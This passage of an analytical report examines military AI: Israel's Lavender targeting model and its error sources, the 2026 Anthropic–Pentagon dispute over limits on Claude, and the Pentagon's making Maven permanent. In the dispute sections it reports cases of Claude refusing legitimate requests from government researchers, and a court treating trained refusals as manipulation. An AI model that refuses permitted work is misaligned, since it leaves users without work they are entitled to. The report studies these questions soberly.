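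The sample check could also have overstated Lavender's accuracy. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team trained Lavender partly on employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and on civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition of a militant, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

Conditions in Gaza changed quickly too. People gave their phones to relatives or lost them, and most of the population fled their homes. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had passed to a son, a brother or another man. In such a war, a model that links people to phones and houses will be affected by both drift and stale data, and a sample from the first two weeks is weak evidence of its accuracy two months later. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that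 the IDF had a process for correcting the model while using it. The IDF says it regularly updates the database and verifies its contents.

### Decisions that a better model cannot make

Some of the harm that the officers describe would have occurred even with a perfect model. Suppose the air force bombs 100 homes, aiming at one man in each, that one in ten of these men is not a militant, and that the rules allow up to 15 other civilian deaths per strike. Up to 1,510 civilians could then die: 1,500 other people in the homes and the ten wrongly identified men. A perfect model would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and reduce the maximum to 1,350. Keeping the imperfect model but lowering the limit to five deaths per strike would reduce it to 510.

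These are maximums, and actual deaths could be much lower. But the comparison shows how much depends on a number that no engineer can calculate from data. B. said the army did lower the limit from 15 to five after the first week and later raised it again. The IDF denies approving civilian deaths by category and says commanders weigh the expected harm against the military advantage of each strike.

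Commanders also decide how long to spend checking. B.'s 20 seconds were enough to hear whether a voice was male or female, which would show that a phone had passed to a wife but not that it had passed to a brother. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and 18,500 hours at half an hour each. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the target centre early in the war. If each had spent 12 hours a day checking names, they would have finished the quick check in under an hour and the longer one in about five days. They had other work, and not all of them were trained analysts, so a proper check would have taken longer. Still, such a short check looks more like a decision about priorities than the limit of what the army could manage.

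One intelligence officer defended that decision to +972 Magazine. He said that senior commanders warranted a full investigation, but that the army could not spare the time to investigate every junior militant and so had to accept mistakes. An army under attack does have to ration its analysts' time, but it could still limit its strikes to the people they had time to check.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds in its observations on Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024). It says people must decide whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and that relying on a single system's output is unlikely to be enough. People also need time to make those decisions and a real opportunity to reject the software's advice.

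### A formula for counting civilians

Staff used software both to find targets and to estimate civilian harm. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The unit's analysts used the phones connected to a nearby mast to estimate how many people remained in a district, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the system showed a green light and a commander could consider bombing it.

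If 10,000 people normally live in a district and the mast detects 2,500 phones, the calculation estimates that 25% of residents remain. But young children may have no phone, and other phones may be switched off or out of power. If only half the people present have a working phone, 5,000 remain and the true figure is 50%. A district average also reveals little about any one building, which may be full of families who have left the empty buildings around it.

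The soldier thought the method was far too simple and said that calling residents would have been slower but more accurate. Developers could have improved the estimate by accounting for people without phones, but the 25% limit would still have been a judgement about risk to civilians.

### Arabic, analysts and warnings

The unit had been arguing about its software for years before the war. An internal audit found that some of its Arabic tools did not recognize important slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, or watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish a coded conversation from one about fruit. Another audit found a language tool less accurate than a human officer, according to the NZ Herald.

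Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, predicted in a book written under a pen name that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. He wanted to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Under Sariel and other leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists, disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. One person told the Post that by October 2023, 60% of the unit's staff worked in technical jobs, double the figure ten years earlier.

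G. and his colleagues were more cautious in their paper. They wanted machines to gradually take over some of the linguists' work, but warned that the unit could lose its language skills and its understanding of the enemy. They also thought that even a perfect transcript would leave out the tone of voice and cultural background that a listener needs. The linguists who understood these things also labelled the training data, so losing them would make the software harder to correct.

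Two former senior military leaders told the Post that the emphasis on technology had weakened a "culture of warning", in which junior analysts could take their concerns directly to top leaders. They consider this change a significant reason for the surprise on 7 October. One experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for crossing the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. The two former leaders were speaking with hindsight, and leaders can also ignore warnings when no AI is involved. Gizmodo's *The Destruction in Gaza Is What the Future of AI Warfare Looks* reports that Sariel later resigned over the failure to prevent the attack.

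The unit's reports to senior commanders also did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, although an analyst could look this up. Commanders therefore could not know when to ask about a model's error rate. The developers worked in the same organisation as the people writing the reports and could easily have added a label, but somebody had to decide that commanders needed it.

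### What closeness made faster

Unit 8200's developers had the data, could talk to the analysts every day and did not need a company's permission to change the software. Engineers and soldiers elsewhere have struggled to arrange much of this. The arrangement probably made the tools better at the jobs the army gave them. If the officers' account is right, it also helped the army bomb the homes of junior militants on a large scale. In earlier wars officers had investigated a few dozen senior targets one by one, which would have been impractical for tens of thousands of people.

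The slow pace of finding targets had also limited the bombing. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that after ten days of fighting in 2021, and three weeks in 2014, the air force had no targets of military value left. Running out of targets gives commanders time to ask whether more bombing would achieve anything. Gospel helped remove that limit. One member of the targeting division said his superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Engineers who listen closely to users under that pressure will learn that the users want more targets.

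Blaise Misztal, a supporter of the systems at the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told the Post that finding and destroying an enemy's weapons faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. The IDF says that its tools make analysts better informed and reduce mistakes. B. trusted Lavender because many soldiers had lost friends or relatives on 7 October, and he considered a statistical system more reliable than a grieving person. But grief and anger could have influenced the people who chose the cut-off and the number of civilians they were willing to kill, and the software would have applied those choices to everyone on the list.

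Working closely together helped some people notice problems. The source who had worked with Lavender's data science team saw that its training data included civil defence workers and understood that this would lead the model to mark more civilians. He said this bothered him, but he did not have the authority to change the definition of a Hamas operative.

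## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, sought by contract the kind of authority that the source who worked with Lavender's data scientists lacked. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When talks failed in February 2026, it ordered Claude removed from its systems as a supply-chain risk. One federal court has found the measures against the company unlawful, while another has upheld a parallel order under a different law. The litigation was still going on in late November.

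### How Claude reached the Pentagon's networks

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That June, Anthropic said it was the first company to put frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose AI models) on classified government networks. In July 2025, Anthropic was one of four American AI companies to receive Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

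The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides agree on most of the facts in it. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Maven was one of the systems that included Claude. The usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded the two uses that later caused the dispute. The Pentagon accepted those terms at the time and, after 18 months of vetting, cleared Anthropic to support top secret projects.

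### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the department, its contractors and its subcontractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two of them.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every contract through which the department buys AI services. His *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in these contracts. The instruction appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

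Relations worsened after an overseas operation. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted in court, this was the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, that January (RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026)). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its main negotiator, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software supplier. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop that use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

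Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, treating Claude as a danger, or treat Claude as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law he could use to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

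Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

### The order to remove Claude

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth banned companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no law gave him the power to impose that ban.

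The formal decision came on 3 March, under two different laws. Negotiations had not quite stopped, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, or until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, so the armed forces entered it with a model their leaders had just decided to remove. CNBC, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support the campaign.

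### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own route of appeal.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law | Section 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
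| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the decision |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She saw no articulable reason to expect sabotage, and noted that Michael had produced the risk assessment one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

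The appeals court in Washington considered a broader law, which covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

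The two courts also weighed similar evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had considered a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that its staff were using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. But the appeals court only had to decide whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable. A commander would most want to know how often Claude Gov would refuse a legitimate military request, and neither ruling establishes that.

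On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive branch's favor since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

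Michael told CNBC on the same day that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which left open whether it still used the model for other work. He also said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. That conflicts with RedState's report that the company allowed Claude to be used in developing weapons, and with the California court's finding that Anthropic insisted on prohibiting only two uses. He may have been referring to the stricter commercial policy.

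### Reliable, lawful and permitted

The parties were arguing about three questions that have to be answered separately: whether Claude is reliable enough for a task, whether the task is lawful, and who may decide to use Claude for it.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it believed that Claude could not yet do this work reliably and that a mistake could be very serious. In principle, tests could settle the matter. Engineers and officers could agree on a set of scenarios and compare the model's errors with those of trained people. A later model might pass, which would greatly weaken the objection.

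The objection to mass surveillance is different because a more accurate model would not remove it and might strengthen it. Amodei argued that AI allows surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records that nobody has time to read together. A language model could combine them into a profile of each person, and this might remain lawful until Congress or a court acted. Anthropic also raised a reliability concern, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it mostly objected to surveillance that the law may allow.

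The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarizes the Pentagon's position that the department, not a company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. The "any lawful use" clause gives the department that decision. It doesn't mean a model is fit for every lawful task, and officers can still refuse to use Claude where it performs badly. But the clause removes a contractual check, so the department's own testing matters more.

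### The case for a developer's limits

A developer knows things about its model that a customer may not. Amodei wrote to Michael on 15 January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic trained Claude and has seen it fail in many settings, including civilian ones, while military testers usually see only the scenarios they thought of. The Patriot case supports this argument. Its crews never heard what the Army's own tests had found, and a contractual limit at least does not depend on such a warning reaching the right officer.

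Anthropic is also responsible for what it sells. If Claude selected a target wrongly, the company could not easily claim ignorance, having already concluded that the model was not ready. Seventeen former national security officials took up this point in October, warning that developers will hesitate to set safeguards if the Pentagon can respond to any it dislikes with a ban, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

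The best reply is that Anthropic knows the model but can't see what the Pentagon uses it for, so the company can't tell whether a particular use is dangerous or whether people are checking the output. A fixed contractual limit may also stay in force after the weakness that justified it is gone. Anthropic could instead describe what it knows in a written warning with test results and leave the decision to the commander.

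That reply works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where part of the danger is what the customer may choose to do. It also assumes that someone with authority will read the warning and act on it. One compromise on reliability would be to prohibit a use until the model passes a test both sides have agreed on. The Pentagon would know how to end the restriction, and Anthropic would have to define "reliable enough".

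### The case for command authority

Hegseth wrote that the fate of the armed forces should not depend on "unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of a software company. It is also harder to hold officers responsible for the attacks they approve if a supplier decides which tools they may use. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

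The most practical worry is that the military might need an exception in the middle of an operation. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. No headquarters could sensibly plan on calling Anthropic for permission in that time, even if the company usually said yes.

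But the call would have applied only to the two excluded uses, and a commander who knew about them could plan to use something else. Anthropic also offered to state in the contract that it had no "right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making", according to sworn testimony quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*. The company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

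A commander with the authority to order any lawful use of Claude still cannot decide well without knowing where it fails. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have protected its authority by declining the contract. Punishing Anthropic as well may make other developers less willing to report weaknesses that commanders need to know about.

### What a supplier can see and change after delivery

Michael's memorandum of 2 March warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The California court found no evidence that it could. Anthropic's unrebutted description of a deployed model was as follows:

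| Action | Can Anthropic do it on Pentagon systems? |
|---|---|
| Read the prompts that users enter | No |
| See the risk scores that a monitor gives those prompts | No |
| Change the model or shut it down | No |
| Enforce the usage policy by technical means | No, only through the contract |
| Supply a new version | Yes, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before they approve it |

The government dropped its claim about access to deployed models. The appeals court still considered the risk sufficient because Anthropic trains each model and could in theory supply an altered one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This is a reasonable worry about any supplier of software that is hard to inspect.

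If an operator ignores a contractual limit, the model may still do the task, whereas a trained refusal leaves the operator without an answer. Tests before deployment will catch common refusals but may miss rare ones. If a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 varied requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen once. A refusal is at least easier for the operator to notice than a wrong answer.

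Michael's memorandum also warned of drift, meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The court accepted that a deployed model is static and can't degrade by itself. That answers Michael's concern but doesn't address drift caused by changing conditions of use. Anthropic can't notice this kind of drift because it can't see the prompts or the results, so the Pentagon's users have to find and report it.

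A company engineer with a security clearance could help here, because an engineer on site can see whatever the command chooses to show, which might include prompts, answers and how staff use them. The engineer could rewrite the model's instructions, fix a faulty data connection or warn that the developer had not tested the model for a task. Changing the model itself would still require a new version and new tests. The engineer could refuse to build something, but could not stop an operator from using what was already installed unless the contract or the software provided a way. Classification rules would also restrict what the engineer could tell colleagues at the company.

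Security clearances do not settle who is in charge. The misunderstanding about Maven arose at Central Command even though some of Palantir's employees there had clearances.

### The terms other laboratories accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break on 27 February. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems.

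The January strategy required the "any lawful use" clause in every new AI contract. If officials followed it, OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the principle that Anthropic rejected. Their agreements may still differ, since a company that accepts all lawful uses can negotiate over where its model runs, who monitors it and whether its engineers stay involved.

OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which usually means software that checks requests and answers separately from the model. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum. OpenAI had just gained business as his company lost it, so his verdict is weak evidence about how well the layer works. The layer's value depends on who controls its settings and who sees what it blocks. Such a layer may do little. Claude Gov's monitor, for example, records a risk score for each prompt but can't stop an answer,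 and Anthropic never sees the score.

Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less vulnerable to any one company's terms. But each new model has its own faults, and approval of one company's model is little evidence that another's is sound.

### Replacing a model in service

Replacing a language model can require changes to the products built around it, even if users still type into the same box and get answers in similar prose. Trade associations told the California court that their members would have to re-engineer products sold to the government to keep their Pentagon contracts.

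The first task is to test the new model on the work the old one did. The Pentagon and its cloud providers gave each version of Claude prompts that imitated real tasks, then compared its answers with a baseline and with human responses. A single average is not enough, because it can hide worse results on part of the work. Suppose a headquarters sorts 900 reports in English and 100 in Persian, and the old model handles 90% of each group correctly. Its replacement handles 94% of the English reports and 70% of the Persian ones. The total sorted correctly rises from 900 to 916, but errors on the Persian reports, which could matter most in a war with Iran, rise from 10 to 30.

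Engineers then have to rewrite the instructions that surround the model. Told to "list confirmed sightings," one model may leave out all single-source reports and another may include them. The new model may also arrange its answers differently, and a program written for the old layout could lose part of them. Officers can define "confirmed" for their headquarters, and engineers can find every place where the software depends on that definition.

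Users need retraining when a new model replaces an old one, even if the screen looks the same. Experienced staff have learned which of the old model's answers to doubt, and those habits may be wrong for the new one. For example, they may check dates, which the new model handles well, and overlook place names that it confuses.

The headquarters should also run both models on the same material for a time, while staff keep relying on the old one. People can then study the cases where the models disagree. This takes extra computing power and staff time, and it won't reveal mistakes that both models make, so someone must also check a sample of the cases where they agree.

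The 180-day phase-out left time for such a comparison, but the people who would have had to make it were busy with the war. The Pentagon began removing Claude earlier in 2026, and the deadline has passed. The California court's findings do not cover which model took over Claude's work in Maven, how the Pentagon tested it or whether the two ran side by side. Michael's remark that the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for war suggests that the replacement is largely complete, but it does not show whether the new model does the work as well.

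## Making the partnership last: money, approvals and careers

The Pentagon can replace Claude in Maven with another company's model, but it has decided to make Maven itself permanent. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to turn it into a program of record, which gives it its own line in the long-term budget and an office responsible for it. The Army is also creating a career path for officers who specialise in AI. Maven began with a few determined officers and friendly contacts, and both changes could make the work depend less on such people. They also add rules and distance to a partnership that developed informally and through close contact.

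### The directive of March 2026

The NGA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) had shared responsibility for Maven since 2022. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the NGA produced the models that recognise objects in images, while the CDAO paid for the licences and managed the functions that handle text. Feinberg's memo of 9 March gave the CDAO 30 days to assume oversight of the whole platform. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) counts almost two dozen tasks in the memo, all due by the end of September.

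| | Before the directive | Under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Administration and oversight | NGA and CDAO | Maven programme office in the CDAO |
| Security approval | NGA | Under secretary for research and engineering |
| Contracts | Maven's own contracts | An existing Army agreement |
| Money | No dedicated line for the platform | Its own line in the five-year budget |

Feinberg let the research and engineering office delay any task that would harm the people using Maven. By early August the Pentagon had appointed Colonel Molly Solsbury, an intelligence officer with long experience in special operations, to direct the programme. With less than two months left, an official said only that the department was continuing "to evaluate programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

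Emelia Probasco, who studied the 18th Airborne Corps's work on Maven, sees both a benefit and a danger in making Maven a program of record. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), she says the services start to organise training and maintenance only when a system gets that status. She blames Maven's shortage of computing power and lack of formal training on not having had it. But she also thinks Maven succeeded "because it has very little structure", and asks whether the change will "squash the innovation".

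Palantir said in 2024 that Project Maven had become a program of record at the NGA the year before, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *ANNOUNCEMENT OF MAVEN SMART SYSTEM LICENSING FOR MARINE CORPS* (2025) already used the term for the platform. The label alone clearly does not produce the training, which depends on whether the services now assign instructors, staff and money.

The transfer may also leave different offices responsible for the software and its models. Katrina Manson told DefenseScoop that she read the memo as leaving the NGA's own Maven work unchanged. If she is right, soldiers who find that a detector fails in snow will report it to an office that runs the platform but does not train the detector. In the 18th Airborne Corps, soldiers could take the same complaint straight to the developers.

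### From one corps to more than 100,000 users

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war with Iran accounts for some of the rise.

The Marine Corps has gone furthest in giving Maven to a whole service. Its first licence, bought in August 2025, gave unlimited accounts to specified commands, but only on the military's secret network. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a wider licence took effect on 1 October 2026. The new licence covers every Marine command, including the reserves, on any network its people may use.

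Since 7 July 2026 all Marine units have had to report their operations through ODIN, an application inside Maven. Military Times' *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026) explains that Marines fill in set fields instead of writing a narrative, and the software combines the entries on a dashboard. This should save a good deal of clerical work, but set fields cover only what the form's designer expected. The analyst who noticed the school at Minab had recorded it as a remark. If ODIN has no place for remarks, or nobody reads them, commanders will miss observations like that one.

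Developers also learn less from usage when it is compulsory. When soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off an algorithm, their developers learned that something was wrong. Terrill, writing for Military Times, reports that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit. Once orders require Marines to open Maven, a figure like that is weak evidence that they find it helpful.

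Handling user reports becomes a different job as the number of users grows. Suppose each user reports one problem a year, and the staff who handle the reports work 250 days. A corps with 500 users would produce two reports a day, which one officer could discuss with the engineers in a short, informal conversation. A system with 100,000 users would produce 400 a day. Somebody would have to sort them, and a report of a slowly failing model may look much like a complaint about a password.

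Users' needs will also conflict. An artillery staff in a fast battle may want to see every weak detection, while a headquarters supervising a ceasefire may want only the strong ones. O'Callaghan could settle this for his own corps. A programme office that serves every command has to impose one answer, add a setting or let each unit build its own version, which somebody must then maintain.

The Marine Corps relies on local "implementation leads" to manage this. Under the first licence, each of its three large field forces had these leads, and company field representatives supported them. In its 2026 message, the Corps asks commands throughout the service to name a lead and identify the leads above and below them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Senior commands also send their lead's name to Project Dynamis, the Marine Corps team introducing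 Maven.

As integrators, these leads could filter the 400 daily reports before they reach headquarters. A lead who knows the unit can tell a misunderstanding from a fault and notice when three battalions have the same problem. But a lead with other full-time duties will have little time for this and will mostly create accounts and arrange classes. The Marine Corps expected so much demand for training in 2025 that Project Dynamis rationed it centrally.

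Project Dynamis also tries to keep engineers and troops in close contact through short software trials. In January and February 2026 it joined the Army's 4th Infantry Division at Fort Carson for 12 days, and its director praised how the division worked "side-by-side with world-class software engineers", according to DVIDS's *Project Dynamis Accelerates Development of Next Generation Battle Management Command and Control* (2026). The arrangement resembles Scarlet Dragon for that division, but other units have no more contact with the engineers than before, and the software they receive will fit the problems that came up at Fort Carson.

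### Logistics, budgets and the owners of data

Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, wants Maven to handle supply chains, unit readiness and budget data as well as targets. He admits the department is better at targeting. He told Harper's conference that it struck 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran but did not understand its "entire data architecture" well enough to plan supplies for a war lasting months.

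Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, a phrase that *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) also uses. Working from one screen saves staff from copying figures between systems, but it may also remove an accidental safeguard. When two separate records of the same missile stock disagree, a clerk knows to go and count the missiles. If two dashboards draw on the same record, they will agree even when that record is wrong.

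Each new field therefore needs people who are responsible for its data. In December 2026 the Marine Corps designated "associate data officers" to manage its data by subject and to appoint "data stewards" under them (Harper, 2026, *Marine Corps issues edict on data domains and stewardship*). This measure comes closer than most to addressing the weakness exposed at Minab. But stewards can keep records current only if they have time to check them and the authority to make other units fix them.

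### Who owns Maven?

Official descriptions of Maven's ownership differ. The Marine Corps message describes it as a "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial platform whose data and interfaces belong to the department. Stanley introduced it in a public demonstration as "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". Both descriptions may be partly right, because Maven has several layers.

| Part of Maven | Who appears to own it | What a change of supplier would involve |
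|---|---|---|
| Stored data | The Pentagon | Converting the data for a new system |
| Interfaces with other systems | The Pentagon | Testing them with a new platform |
| Underlying platform | Palantir | Replacing it |
| Tools and settings that units build | Public statements leave this open | Probably rebuilding most of them |

The bottom row may matter most to a headquarters. Over several years, its staff will have used Palantir's tools to set thresholds, arrange displays and write small programs that reflect how the unit works. Even if the Pentagon legally owns that work, much of it may run only on Palantir's platform. The unit could keep a written description of each procedure and rebuild it elsewhere, but few staffs document their procedures well enough to do this.

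Every useful tool that a unit builds therefore makes switching vendors more expensive. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Maven became the military's main command platform, it would lock the department in with Palantir "for a decade". The Pentagon set a ceiling of $480 million on its Maven contract in 2024, and a year later raised it to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. For the 2027 fiscal year alone, it asked for more than $1.5 billion to widen access.

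After the break with Anthropic, Emil Michael promised that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on one AI model. Palantir says its software works with many models. But being able to switch models does little to reduce dependence on Palantir's platform, and the program of record makes that platform more permanent. The Pentagon could still gain some bargaining power by insisting on documented interfaces and paying another firm to run a few functions alongside Palantir's, as the Air Force does in its trials.

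Poland has tried to limit its dependence in a different way. It agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, which its forces will call Saturn. Its defence minister said "all of the keys, servers and information" would belong exclusively to the Polish military, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. That protects Polish secrets and makes it harder for anyone abroad to switch the system off. Poland will still need Palantir for new versions and repairs unless it learns to maintain the software itself.

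### One budget for building, another for upkeep

American defence budgets keep money for development, purchases and operations separate, and officials can't freely move it between them. This works for equipment like trucks, which engineers finish designing before mechanics start to maintain them, but retraining a recognition model doesn't fit clearly into one category. If an enemy starts to cover its trucks with new netting, retraining the model to recognise them could count as repair, because it restores lost accuracy, or as development, because engineers are making something new. The model will keep missing trucks for as long as officials disagree about which money to use.

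When Congress doesn't pass a budget by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps spending near the previous year's level and generally forbids new projects. In 2022 such a resolution held up the first transfer of parts of Maven to the CDAO. Margaret Palmieri, the office's deputy chief, called the resolution "really the one thing that has prevented the whole transition" (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). A program of record has a safer place in the plan, but Congress still has to provide the money each year.

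Congress has tried one remedy since the 2021 fiscal year, a pilot scheme that lets selected software programmes pay for development, purchase and upkeep from a single budget category. A subscription such as Maven's has a similar effect, because the price can include improvements as well as support. But a subscription also gives the supplier more say over which improvements come first. A command that wants a warning about old target records may have to wait while the company builds a feature for a larger customer, unless the contract reserves some engineers' time for the command's requests.

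### Approval that outlasts six development cycles

Software needs a formal security approval, called an authority to operate, before it can run on a military network. An official examines how the software stores data, who can access it and how an intruder might get in. Stanley said that approval can take up to 18 months and that the department is reviewing the process, according to ExecutiveGov. The 18th Airborne Corps could complete six of its 90-day cycles in that time. By the time a tool is approved, the soldiers who asked for it may have left, and the problem may have changed.

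Caution is justified because a platform that holds targets, troop positions and supply data is attractive to hackers. A former senior official told DefenseScoop that the rush to expand Maven had probably left flaws in its security.

The Marine Corps found a sensible way to shorten the wait for small tools. Under its *ANNOUNCEMENT OF ENTERPRISE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE, DATA, AND SOFTWARE INFORMATION RESOURCE MANUAL* (2026), a tool that a unit builds on an approved platform, such as Maven, needs no further security action if it stays within the scope of the platform's approval. Tools that use personal or medical information still need a privacy assessment and specific approval.

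This shortcut makes a sergeant's idea practical in days, but it can also deepen dependence on Palantir. Units have a strong reason to build on Maven, because an equally good tool on an unapproved platform might wait a year and a half. People may also assume that a secure tool is accurate, when a program on an approved platform can still add up ammunition wrongly. The Marine Corps reviews the tools every three months to check that they comply with its rules on managing software, not to test whether their answers are still right.

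### Secrets that separate engineers from the problem

Classification limits the partnership, most obviously because an engineer without a clearance can't look at the image that a model got wrong. Companies using Ukraine's footage face the same problem. Soldiers could recreate the scene with their own vehicles and send unclassified pictures, but this takes time and may leave out the detail that caused the failure.

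Mazol said the department also can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. It has to use secure computers, which are scarce, so a retraining job may wait behind other work even when the engineers and the images are ready. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme of government-owned data centres run by contractors. It also wants smaller, containerised computers near the fighting. The added computing capacity would help with retraining, but it would not increase the number of engineers cleared to see the data.

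Secrecy also limits what units learn from each other. A 2025 Government Accountability Office (GAO) report, cited by CSIS, found that the Pentagon's efforts to link its command systems suffered from restrictive data rules and "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned". The Marine Corps directs Maven users to three places for advice: its own collection of lessons, the Army's collection and a chat channel on the secret network. A Marine with a failing tool may have to search all three, and the solution may be stored somewhere else that the Marine doesn't have permission to access.

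### Fewer people to test independently

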